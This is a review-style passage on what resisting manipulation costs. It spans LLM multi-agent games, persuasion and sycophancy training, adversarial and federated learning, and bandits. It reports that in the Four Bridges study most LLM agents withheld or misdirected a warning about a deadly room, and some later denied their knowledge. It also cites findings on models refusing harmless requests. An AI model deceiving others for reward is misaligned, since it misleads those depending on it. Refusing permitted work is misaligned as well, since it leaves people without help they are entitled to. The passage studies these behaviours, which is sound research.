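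Resisting manipulation can reduce cooperation, but that isn't always a loss. In a simulation in *LLM Constitutional Multi-Agent Governance* (de Curtò and de Zarzà, 2026), filtering out manipulative messages lowered cooperation from 87 to 80 per cent. It fell to 77 per cent when the system also favoured gentler messages and weakened their effect on the agents. Agents in the model cooperate more when more influence reaches them, so some fall was inevitable. But the blocked messages used fear or exaggeration, and the cooperation they produced may not have benefited the agents who cooperated.

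### Honest warnings in Four Bridges

*Four Bridges* (Casey, Simeone and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models would share a warning when keeping quiet brought them a higher reward. Four agents in a Minecraft world choose among four rooms. Three contain food and the fourth is a "death room". One agent, the informed agent, learns which room is deadly, and the others don't know that anyone knows this. The agents talk for 35 seconds, then have another 35 seconds to cast a public and final vote for a room.

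An agent earns 2 points if it is alone in a food room and 1 if it shares the room with one other agent. Three or more agents in the same food room earn nothing. An agent loses 1 point if it enters the death room or doesn't vote.

If the agents spread out, one to a room, the informed agent can take a safe room and earn 2, while the other three average 1. If everyone knows which room to avoid, they do best when two agents have a room each and the other two share one, for an average of 1.5. A warning can therefore raise the others' average from 1 to 1.5, but if chance decides who shares, it lowers the informed agent's average from 2 to 1.5.

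Eight models each played the informed agent 49 times, for a total of 392 runs. The table shows how many runs Casey and colleagues classified as deceptive, honest or mixed.

| Informed agent | Deceptive | Mixed | Honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 49 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 49 | 0 | 0 |
| Grok 4.6 | 49 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44 | 4 | 1 |
| GLM-5.2 | 38 | 5 | 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 29 | 12 | 8 |
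| GPT-5.6 Luna | 24 | 5 | 20 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3 | 1 | 45 |

Overall, 73 per cent of runs were deceptive under a broad definition that includes silence. In 159 runs, the informed agent suggested the death room to another agent. In 122, it said nothing or endorsed a plan that sent someone there. It made a false statement about the rooms or its own knowledge in only one run. Every agent was told to maximise its score, so some models may have treated secrecy as part of the game.

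Honest warnings helped surprisingly little. At least one uninformed agent entered the death room in 81 per cent of the runs in which the informed agent named it outright, compared with 95 per cent of the other runs. To explain this, Casey and colleagues examined the 237 agents that an honest informed agent had warned. About half voiced doubt by challenging the warning, asking for a justification or questioning its credibility. Of the doubters, 44 per cent entered the death room, compared with 21 per cent of the rest.

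### Did doubt cause the losses?

Doubting a warning could well lead an agent into the death room. Suppose the other three agents have each taken a different room, leaving empty only the one the warning named. An agent earns 2 for entering the empty room if it is safe, earns 1 for joining another agent in a safe room, and loses 1 if it enters the death room. If the other three rooms are equally likely to be deadly, the agent should expect to earn more in the empty room unless it thinks the warning has at least a 45 per cent chance of being true.

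But Casey and colleagues did not control which agents doubted, so something else, such as a short, unconvincing warning, may have led the same agents both to doubt and to enter. An agent that already planned to enter the room also had a reason to argue with the warning. In a related experiment, one agent had claimed the death room before hearing a true warning. It replied that nobody could know which room was deadly, accused the sender of wanting a food room, and kept to its plan.

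Casey and colleagues ruled out one version of this explanation. Only 15 of the 237 agents had already been assigned the death room when the first warning arrived, and 20 per cent of those voiced doubt, compared with 54 per cent of the rest. Differences between models don't fully explain the gap either, since Grok 4.6 entered the death room 92 per cent of the time when it voiced doubt and 39 per cent when it didn't. A better test would give randomly chosen agents a reason to distrust warnings and compare their losses with the other agents' losses.

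### Changing the sender's situation

In another 392 runs, Casey and colleagues told every agent that one of them knew which room was deadly, without saying who. Deception fell sharply in six of the eight models, including from 90 per cent to zero for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 100 to 18 per cent for Claude Opus 5, but stayed high for Claude Fable 5 and Grok 4.6. The number of honest runs rose from 80 to 229, and an uninformed agent entered the death room in only one of those 229.

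Casey and colleagues suggest that the other agents pressed the informed agent to identify itself, so it could no longer stay silent and had to either share what it knew or deny knowing it. Runs built on a false statement rose from 1 to 42, and in 39 of those 42 the informed agent denied having the information. The explanation comes from reading transcripts, and nobody has tested it separately.

The announcement also gave the other agents a reason to believe a warning. In the original game, they had no reason to think anyone could know which room was deadly, so doubt was sensible. Adding this one sentence therefore made senders more honest and receivers more trusting. Making receivers more suspicious instead would probably have led them to reject more true warnings. This suggests that changing a sender's incentives can preserve more cooperation than increasing receivers' suspicion, although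 Casey and colleagues did not compare the two directly.

Telling the informed agent that the death room was permanently fatal substantially changed the behaviour of only Claude Opus 5, whose deception fell from 100 to 76 per cent. Most of the models seem to have responded more to their own position than to the harm they might cause. *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues, 2026) found that agents in a resource game lied less and used less of the shared resource when they could see how much was left.

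How a sender gives a warning also matters. Casey and colleagues tried two ways of making the open model Qwen3.6-27B more honest. Adjusting the model's internal activity as it ran eliminated deceptive runs at full strength, while a form of training reduced them to 6 per cent. The adjusted model wrote longer warnings, which 4 per cent of listeners doubted. The trained model wrote one-line warnings, which 37 per cent doubted, and an uninformed agent still entered the death room in 22 per cent of its runs. The two versions may have differed in other ways, and a dishonest sender can also write long warnings.

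### Epistemic vigilance

In people too, communication could stay reliable because listeners are careful or because speakers are honest. Dan Sperber, Hugo Mercier and colleagues introduced the term "epistemic vigilance" in 2010 for the ways people avoid being misinformed. People judge whether a speaker is competent and well-meaning, and whether a claim fits what they already know. A vigilant listener still accepts claims that survive scrutiny, so vigilance differs from distrust. Sperber and colleagues argued that without vigilance, lying would benefit speakers so much that listening would no longer be worthwhile.

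The philosopher Kourken Michaelian objected in 2013 that people are too poor at detecting lies for their vigilance to explain why most of what they hear is true. Michaelian thought the honesty of speakers explained much more. Sperber replied that speakers are honest because listeners are vigilant. The Deceiver's Game supports Sperber to the extent that committed investigators made other agents more honest, and *Four Bridges* does too if its agents became honest because others questioned them. But listeners don't have to be good at spotting lies for their vigilance to keep speakers honest, as long as speakers expect some lies to be discovered.

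Vigilance is also uneven. *Under the Influence* (2026) cites evidence that people's use of advice fits a model in which they reason about the adviser's motives, but also that listeners are not vigilant about some inferences a speaker can lead them to draw. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) found that six language models reliably detected fabricated statistics in isolation but treated them as valid when combining several sources. Some models identified the fabrication while reasoning but still endorsed the source.

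### Training models to resist and to accept

Developers often train models only to resist pressure. Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, introduced a method that trains models both to resist persuasion and to accept it. They had two language models argue about trivia questions and generated several possible replies at each turn. They scored each reply by how many correct answers it contained or led to later, and trained models to prefer the higher-scoring ones. The training examples included good reasons to hold firm and good reasons to give way.

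The table shows how often Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, gave the right answer after another agent argued for or against it.

| Training | Other agent argues for a wrong answer | Other agent argues for the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27% | 59% |
| Accept only | 28% | 57% |
| Resist only | 55% | 19% |
| Balanced | 62% | 60% |

The 70-billion-parameter version did worse on both tests after training only to resist, partly because it sometimes learned to refuse to answer. When Stengel-Eskin and colleagues paired this resistance-trained model with an untrained 8-billion-parameter model, it kept disagreeing and lowered its partner's accuracy. With balanced training, the pair averaged 74.2 per cent, compared with 71.7 per cent when neither had extra training, and which model answered first mattered much less.

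Stengel-Eskin and colleagues could predict 96 per cent of a balanced model's decisions to change its answer from the probabilities it had assigned to the two answers. The model had learned to accept whichever answer it found more plausible. This works well when the model's knowledge is good, but such a model may reject a surprising truth or accept a plausible lie.

In *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs*, Tan, Chin and colleagues (2025) trained the same small model to withstand three rounds of persuasion. The table shows their results and the *d*′ values calculated from them.

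| Questions | Training | Switches to a wrong answer when misled | Accepts valid corrections | *d*′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | None | 94% | 72% | −1.0 |
| Safety | Resist only | 1% | 1% | 0.2 |
| Safety | Balanced | 14% | 70% | 1.6 |
| Knowledge | None | 97% | 99% | 0.4 |
| Knowledge | Resist only | 7% | 14% | 0.4 |
| Knowledge | Balanced | 74% | 89% | 0.6 |

Balanced training made the model much better at telling good persuasion from bad on safety questions, but hardly any better on knowledge questions. This may be because the model can recognise a safe answer by its general character, but can't easily judge a factual correction without knowing the fact.

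The better training therefore depends on how common manipulation is, much as a bird's best acceptance threshold depends on how common cuckoos are. If both kinds of error are equally harmful, training only to resist produces more right answers on knowledge questions when fewer than about 47 per cent of challenges are valid, but on safety questions only when fewer than about 16 per cent are.

Later studies have found similar trade-offs. In *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025), models trained on examples of not giving in to users accepted only 27 to 47 per cent of valid corrections. A reinforcement learning method raised this to between 65 and 80 per cent.

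*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tested how models respond to bare disagreement and to real evidence separately. On one set of fact-checking questions, training Llama-3.1-8B to resist pressure reduced how often it gave in by 33 percentage points, but also reduced how often it corrected its errors in response to evidence by about 50 points. Even training models to resist pressure and respond to evidence at the same time failed to improve both in 7 of 16 combinations of model and dataset. Many of the same internal components drive both behaviours, which may be why it is hard to change one without the other.

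Instructions don't solve the problem either. Basta and colleagues told seven models to change an answer only if rechecking it or verifiable evidence supported the change. The instruction mostly changed how readily the models conceded, and it improved discrimination in only one of them.

### How the cost of checking affects trust

An agent that can't judge a claim by its content may be able to check what its partner does. *Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) models users who repeatedly decide whether to adopt an AI system, and creators who make their systems safe or unsafe. In the model, trust means checking less often.

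In the main example, a safe system gives its user 4 points per round and an unsafe one takes away 0.8. A creator earns 4 points for each round of use, but loses 0.5 for making a system safe or 0.1 as a penalty for selling an unsafe one. Each user and creator can interact for ten rounds, but users who check stop adopting after seeing an unsafe system. The table shows users' average payoffs per round when each check takes 0.5 points from the user.

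| User's strategy | Safe creator | Unsafe creator |
|---|---|---|
| Always adopts, never checks | 4.00 | −0.80 |
| Tit for tat, checks every round | 3.50 | −0.58 |
| Tit for tat, checks a quarter of the time after three safe rounds | 3.76 | −0.58 |
| Tit for tat, checks a quarter of the time after three unsafe rounds | 3.50 | −0.32 |
| Never adopts | 0 | 0 |

If every user is willing to adopt at first, creators earn more by being safe as long as at least about one user in nine checks. An unsafe creator earns 3.9 per round from a user who never checks, but an average of 0.39 from one who does, because that user leaves after the first round. A safe creator earns 3.5 from either. But while creators are safe, users who never check do slightly better, so checking tends to decline, as it does in the Deceiver's Game.

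In finite populations, users who adjusted how often they checked were the most common when a check cost up to about 0.2. Under replicator dynamics, a cost of 0.5 made both vigilance and safety rise and fall in cycles, and a cost of 1 led users to refuse adoption and creators to make unsafe systems. At a cost of 1, a user facing an unsafe creator gets −1.08 from tit for tat, worse than the −0.80 from adopting blindly. Users do best by not adopting, but then a safe creator loses 0.5 per round while an unsafe creator loses nothing, so no creator has a reason to become safe and win the users back.

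Trust was more durable when users and creators learned by trial and error. Because some users kept trying other strategies, a few continued to check, and cooperation collapsed only when the cost reached about 2. When agents experimented ten times as often, 56 per cent of creators stayed safe even at that cost.

A penalty above 0.5 would make safety more profitable even if no user checked. But the model applies this penalty automatically to every unsafe creator with a customer. In reality, a regulator would have to find the unsafe systems, so some of the work of checking would shift from users to the regulator.

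### When distrust makes dishonesty pay

Resistance supports cooperation when it gives senders a reason to be honest. Suppose a sender gains 4 from an accepted offer, and being honest reduces the sender's payoff by 0.5 whether or not the receiver accepts. If the receiver accepts a share *H* of honest offers and *F* of dishonest ones, the sender does better by being honest when 4*H* − 0.5 is greater than 4*F*. The receiver's acceptance rate must therefore be more than 12.5 percentage points higher for honest offers than for dishonest ones.

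| Receiver | Honest offers accepted | Dishonest offers accepted | Honest sender earns | Dishonest sender earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credulous | 95% | 90% | 3.30 | 3.60 |
| Selective | 90% | 30% | 3.10 | 1.20 |
| Distrustful | 10% | 3% | −0.10 | 0.12 |

The distrustful receiver is deceived least often, but it rejects nine in ten honest partners and makes dishonesty the better choice again. A receiver might still accept this where a single deception would be ruinous or honest offers are very rare.

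Selective resistance is easiest when the receiver has evidence that a manipulator can't fake. In a second experiment by Basta and colleagues, models acted as customer-support agents that could change an account only after a system message confirmed the user's identity. Five of the seven models never broke this rule under pressure, including some that readily abandoned correct answers.

A distrustful agent also needs a way to find out that its partners have changed. In the model by Bashir and colleagues, users who have given up on a creator after three unsafe rounds still check it a quarter of the time, and return if they find it has become safe. Users who never adopt don't check, so a creator can't win them over by improving.

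## What does resistance cost in speed of learning?

An agent that changes its mind slowly limits what a manipulator can gain, but it also adapts slowly when the world really changes. As an illustration, suppose a client estimates how many weeks a bidder's jobs take, and after each report moves its estimate a fraction *a* of the way towards the reported figure. A manipulator then makes three reports in a row that are all wrong by the same amount. When *a* is 0.5, the gap between the estimate and the false figure halves each time, so the estimate moves by 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5 per cent, of the error. When *a* is 0.1, it moves by only 1 − 0.9³, or 27.1 per cent. The estimate would move by the same percentages if the reports were accurate and the job times had really changed.

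Now suppose every report is honest, but the true time rises by *d* with each job. The estimate falls further behind until each correction equals the rise, which happens when the gap is *d*/*a*.

| | *a* = 0.5 | *a* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Shift after three false reports | 87.5% of the error | 27.1% |
| Shift left after three honest reports | 10.9% | 19.8% |
| Lag behind a steady change | 2*d* | 10*d* |

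The cautious client also recovers more slowly. Its error is smaller but lasts longer, so the three false reports distort both estimates by the same total over all rounds. Caution therefore helps mainly when one large error does more harm than several small ones. However rare liars are, the cautious client's estimate also lags five times as far behind for every honest bidder whose speed is changing. Tight feedback in a brain has the same drawback.

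### Filtering by source or by surprise

The client could instead set *a* to 0.5 for bidders with a good record and 0.1 for strangers. It would then keep up with proven bidders, and a lying stranger would move its estimate by only 27.1 per cent. But honest strangers would still suffer from its slow learning, and a bidder could get the faster rate by doing a few small jobs honestly before starting to lie. The client would also need a way to learn who is reliable.

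A client can filter reports by how surprising they are, without keeping a record of each source. Suppose it keeps *a* at 0.5 but ignores any report more than three weeks away from its estimate. A lie of four weeks then has no effect. However, if an honest bidder's jobs suddenly take four weeks longer, the client ignores every later report and never catches up. The limit also has to be larger than the normal lag of *d*/*a*, so a slow learner needs a limit five times as large as a fast one does.

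A manipulator can also stay just inside the limit. If each report is 2.9 weeks above the client's current estimate, ten reports raise the estimate by 14.5 weeks. *Delayed Momentum Aggregation* (2025) describes the same weakness in machine learning, where small distortions within the normal variation of honest data get through a filter and accumulate.

### When reluctant cooperators help deceivers

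Slow learning can have opposite effects on an individual and in a population. In *Strategy dependent learning activity in cyclic dominant systems*, Szolnoki and Chen (2020) used the same lattice version of the game in which Szolnoki and Perc had found that deducting more from deceivers' payoffs for disguise could help them. Szolnoki and Chen made players of one strategy less likely to switch to any other.

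When conditional cooperators changed less readily, deceivers became more common, even though deceivers spread by displacing cooperators. At first, the change protects cooperators, so their number grows and they displace more open defectors. Open defectors displace deceivers because they don't give up any payoff to maintain a disguise. With fewer open defectors, deceivers are displaced less often, and their share rises until their gains and losses balance again.

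A simplified calculation without a lattice shows the size of the effect. If each strategy displaces the next at the same rate, each has a third of the population at the balance point. If deceivers displace cooperators at half that rate, the shares become 40 per cent deceivers, 40 per cent cooperators and 20 per cent open defectors. Reluctant cooperators also switch to open defection less often. If this makes them displace open defectors a fifth faster, deceivers become the largest group, with 44 per cent, against 37 per cent for cooperators.

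The effect lasts only while all three strategies survive, and it disappeared when disguises reduced payoffs so much that open defectors died out. Helping cooperators in this game would require making open defectors slower to change, although the gain in the simulations was modest.

Slow learners were more helpful in Wolfe and Plotkin's simulations, where they preserved reciprocity until others could benefit from it. More variation in learning rates also let populations cooperate when cooperation brought smaller benefits relative to its cost. But those populations contained no disguised defectors, and agents kept their learning rates when they changed strategy, whereas in Szolnoki and Chen's model a cooperator that becomes a deceiver loses its reluctance.

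### Accuracy lost to adversarial training

The best measurements of how much resistance slows a single learner come from image recognition. An attacker can make a classifier mislabel a picture by changing its pixels so slightly that a person wouldn't notice. The usual defence is adversarial training, which generates such pictures during training and teaches the classifier to label them correctly. If finding each alteration takes ten steps, each as long as an ordinary training step, training takes about eleven times as long.

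*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained classifiers with ordinary ones, of the same or a similar design where possible. The table shows average accuracy on four tests. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain small pictures in 10 and 100 classes, and ImageNet contains larger pictures in 1,000 classes.

| Test | Ordinary pictures | Attacked pictures | Points lost on ordinary pictures |
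|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, limit on change to each pixel | 87.5% | 53.4% | 7.6 |
| CIFAR-10, limit on total change | 91.8% | 76.4% | 3.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 17.5 |
| ImageNet | 73.1% | 46.7% | 8.5 |

About half of the comparisons used a similar design because no figure existed for the exact one. Among exact matches, the average loss ranged from 4.0 to 14.0 points. These figures are largely historical, since the newest classifier dates from 2024. The average accuracy of robust classifiers on ordinary ImageNet pictures had already risen from 63 per cent for those published in 2019 to 77 per cent for those published in 2024.

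Newer methods can reduce the loss further. *Anchored Rank-Adversarial Fine-Tuning of Pretrained Visual Place Recognition Models* (2026) tested a method called ARAFT on two models that recognise where a photograph was taken. After three passes through the training data, plain adversarial training had lowered ordinary accuracy by 9.5 and 6.9 points, while ARAFT had lowered it by 2.2 and 1.4. ARAFT eventually reached 47 and 55 per cent accuracy under attack while losing less than 5 points of ordinary accuracy. Plain adversarial training exceeded those scores only after losing 14.3 and 13.0 points.

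Extra computation may also make learners more robust with less loss of accuracy. *TASER* (2026) describes an addition to adversarial training that increased training time by 17 to 27 per cent. It raised robustness by an average of 6.3 points and lowered ordinary accuracy by 0.5 points, a drop that could be due to chance. The same addition made ordinary training take 2.45 times as long.

Training against too strong an attacker can reduce accuracy on unaltered inputs while adding little resistance. In an experiment in *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (2025), training against larger alterations cut accuracy on unaltered inputs from 82.1 to 77.6 per cent, while accuracy under a demanding standard attack rose only from 50.7 to 50.9 per cent.

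Some language models are overcautious without being safer. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) found almost no correlation, across 21 models, between how often a model refused harmless requests and how often it complied with harmful ones (*r* = −0.03). The models refused between 0.3 and 41 per cent of harmless requests. But they differ in many ways, and making any one of them safer might still lead it to refuse more harmless requests.

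Better training can't always remove the whole loss. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) cites a proof that accuracy and robustness conflict for some kinds of data, and research that attributes the conflict to cues that are useful but easy to alter. Suppose an object's shape identifies it 85 per cent of the time, and faint textures identify it 99 per cent of the time but can be reversed by an attacker. A classifier that uses texture would score 99 per cent on ordinary pictures and 1 per cent under attack, while one that uses only shape would score 85 per cent on both. No amount of data or computation would give a classifier 99 per cent on both.

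### Extra data and extra training runs

Reaching low swap regret takes more rounds than reaching low regret, and part of that delay is unavoidable. Learning to classify altered examples also seemed slower than ordinary learning, because the best guarantees for it required far more data.

Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, proved that robust learning can be done with about as much data as ordinary learning, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. Ordinary learning needs data roughly in proportion to *D*, the VC dimension of the rules the learner chooses from, which is the largest number of examples that those rules can label in every possible way. The earlier guarantee for robust learning was proportional to *D* × *D*\*, where *D*\* is a related number that can be as large as 2^(*D*+1) − 1. Hanneke and Shaeiri reduced this to *D*, so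 when *D* is 10, the factor falls from as much as 20,470 to 10.

The method trains many classifiers adversarially on random parts of the data and combines their predictions by vote. An attacker may be able to fool each classifier with some alteration, but to fool the vote it needs a single alteration that fools at least half of them.

This result is consistent with the shape and texture example, because it guarantees that the learner comes close to the best available rule under attack, and that rule may be much less accurate than the best rule for ordinary pictures. The result also concerns the worst case over all kinds of data. Hanneke and Shaeiri note that earlier research proved that resistance requires more data for particular kinds.

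Montasser (2026), in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, independently found a similar method and proved that some of the extra computation is unavoidable. For some problems, a learner that can use adversarial training only as a ready-made procedure must run it at least *D*\* times, however much data it has. When *D* is 10, that can mean 2,047 runs, whereas ordinary learning needs only three. For many common kinds of rule, though, *D*\* is no larger than *D*. A learner that can do more than run the procedure might avoid this limit.

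### Shared training with malicious contributors

In federated learning, many devices or organisations train one model without pooling their data. Each contributor calculates a change to the model from its own data, and a server combines the changes. Researchers call contributors that may send anything "Byzantine". If the server takes a simple average, a single Byzantine contributor can ruin the model. A common defence against *g* attackers is the trimmed mean. For each model parameter, the server drops the *g* highest and *g* lowest changes and averages the rest.

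Chen, Zhang and Huang (2025) tested this in *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning*, using 16 contributors and images from CIFAR-10. The table shows the trained model's accuracy. Guessing would give 10 per cent.

| Attackers guarded against | No attackers, similar data | No attackers, different data | Four attackers, similar data | Four attackers, different data |
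|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.2% | 65.6% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 3 | 78.3% | 51.9% | 25.7% | 11.5% |
| 4 | 77.9% | 48.5% | 75.8% | 54.6% |
| 7 | 77.9% | 43.4% | 74.0% | 43.7% |

Needless caution lowered accuracy by about 2 points when contributors had similar data, but by 22 points when their data differed a lot. Underestimating the number of attackers was much worse. The attackers sent only random numbers, so the experiment measures the accuracy lost to caution better than it measures protection against a clever attacker.

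Chen and colleagues also proved that some of this loss is unavoidable. With *n* contributors, *f* of them malicious, any rule that meets a standard definition of robustness can leave a permanent error of at least

*G*² × *g*/(*n* − *f* − *g*),

where *G* measures how much the honest contributors differ. With 16 contributors and no attackers, the fraction is 0.33 when the server guards against four and 0.78 when it guards against seven.

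Longer training doesn't remove this error, because a server can't always distinguish a liar from an honest contributor with unusual data. If one hospital in ten reports a very different pattern of disease, it may have different patients or be lying. A server that receives the same reports in both cases must treat them alike, so it will be wrong in one.

Resistance also slows training when everyone's data are similar. Shi, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Complexity in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Stochastic Optimization with Data Heterogeneity*, proved that, for a standard class of problems, the number of rounds needed grows at least in proportion to

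(*σ*²/*ε*²) × [*ρδ* + 1/((1 − *δ*)*n*)].

Here *σ*² is the variance of the random noise in each contributor's updates, *ε* is the error the server will accept, *δ* is the share of contributors it guards against, and *ρ* is lower for better ways of combining updates. The table assumes that *σ*²/*ε*² is 10,000 and *ρ* is as low as possible, and it ignores constant factors.

| Contributors | Rounds if all are honest | Rounds when guarding against 10% |
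|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 2,400 |
| 100 | 100 | 1,400 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 1,300 |

Adding honest contributors normally speeds up training because their noise averages out. But attackers can hide within the noise of individual contributors, which doesn't shrink as more join, so resistance removes most of the benefit of working together. The bound covers even the worst rule that meets the definition of robustness, so a particular rule may do better. Shi and colleagues cite an earlier bound for the best rule that ignores contributors' identities. It is lower, but part of it, about 100 rounds in this example, also doesn't shrink as more join.

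Other losses come from the method. Ruan, Wang and Liu (2026) proved in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD* that random noise leaves a permanent error if contributors send only their latest updates, but not if each sends a running average of its updates. Each contributor moves its average part of the way towards each new update, as the cautious client does with its estimate. The noise in honest contributors' updates then cancels out over time, which makes it harder for attackers to hide, and the guaranteed rate of learning stays the same. The error from differences in data remains. Servers could reduce it by scoring each contributor's reliability, but Ruan and colleagues note that this typically requires clean reference data, which servers often lack.

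In experiments in *Heterogeneity-Oblivious Robust Federated Learning* (2025), training took noticeably longer to reach the same accuracy with the median or trimmed mean as the aggregation rule than with a newer method.

### Learners that lose little when nobody cheats

A client that learns about bidders only by hiring them faces a bandit problem, in which a learner repeatedly chooses among several options and sees only the reward from the one it chose. A manipulator may alter some of the rewards. Suppose the learner would lose 100 points while finding the best option, and the alterations add up to 50 points.

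Early guarantees, from 2018, multiplied the ordinary loss by the amount of alteration, which would give 5,000 points in this example, ignoring constants. *A Near-optimal, Scalable and Parallelizable Framework for Stochastic Bandits* (2025) lists methods whose guarantees add the two instead, giving 150. Such a learner loses about 100 points if nobody cheats, so resistance adds almost nothing to its loss in that case. *Robust and Computationally Efficient Linear Contextual Bandits under Adversarial Corruption* (2026) describes an additive guarantee as optimal for a version of the problem in which rewards depend on known features of the options.

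These guarantees protect against occasional cheating. If a manipulator can alter every reward, the total alteration can grow as fast as the number of rounds, and the guarantees become useless. The guarantees also measure only the learner's loss, not whether honest partners stay with it.

### Speed, resistance and cooperation together

No published experiment seems to have measured learning speed, resistance to manipulation and cooperation in the same population. Szolnoki and Chen came close with a simulation that varied how readily agents changed strategy and counted both cooperators and deceivers. But they kept the cooperators' ability to detect defectors fixed, and they set the cooperators' reluctance to change strategy directly instead of letting it result from resisting manipulation. Wolfe and Plotkin varied learning rates and measured cooperation, but included no agents that set out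 to exploit the others. The studies of adversarial and federated training measured accuracy and resistance, but gave honest participants no reason to defect.

*Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026) suggests that studying these effects separately could be misleading. Agents trained against varied opponents learned to adapt to a partner within a single episode, which allowed a new agent to learn to extort unfair cooperation from them. But when two such extortioners trained against each other, each pushed the other into cooperating more. An agent that adapted too slowly to be extorted might therefore have missed this cooperation too. The experiment examined these steps one at a time and did not vary how fast the agents adapted.

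A direct test would mix manipulators and honest partners in one population and vary agents' updating rates independently of their filters. It would measure how much agents lose to manipulators, how soon they notice that an honest partner has changed, and how often they cooperate.
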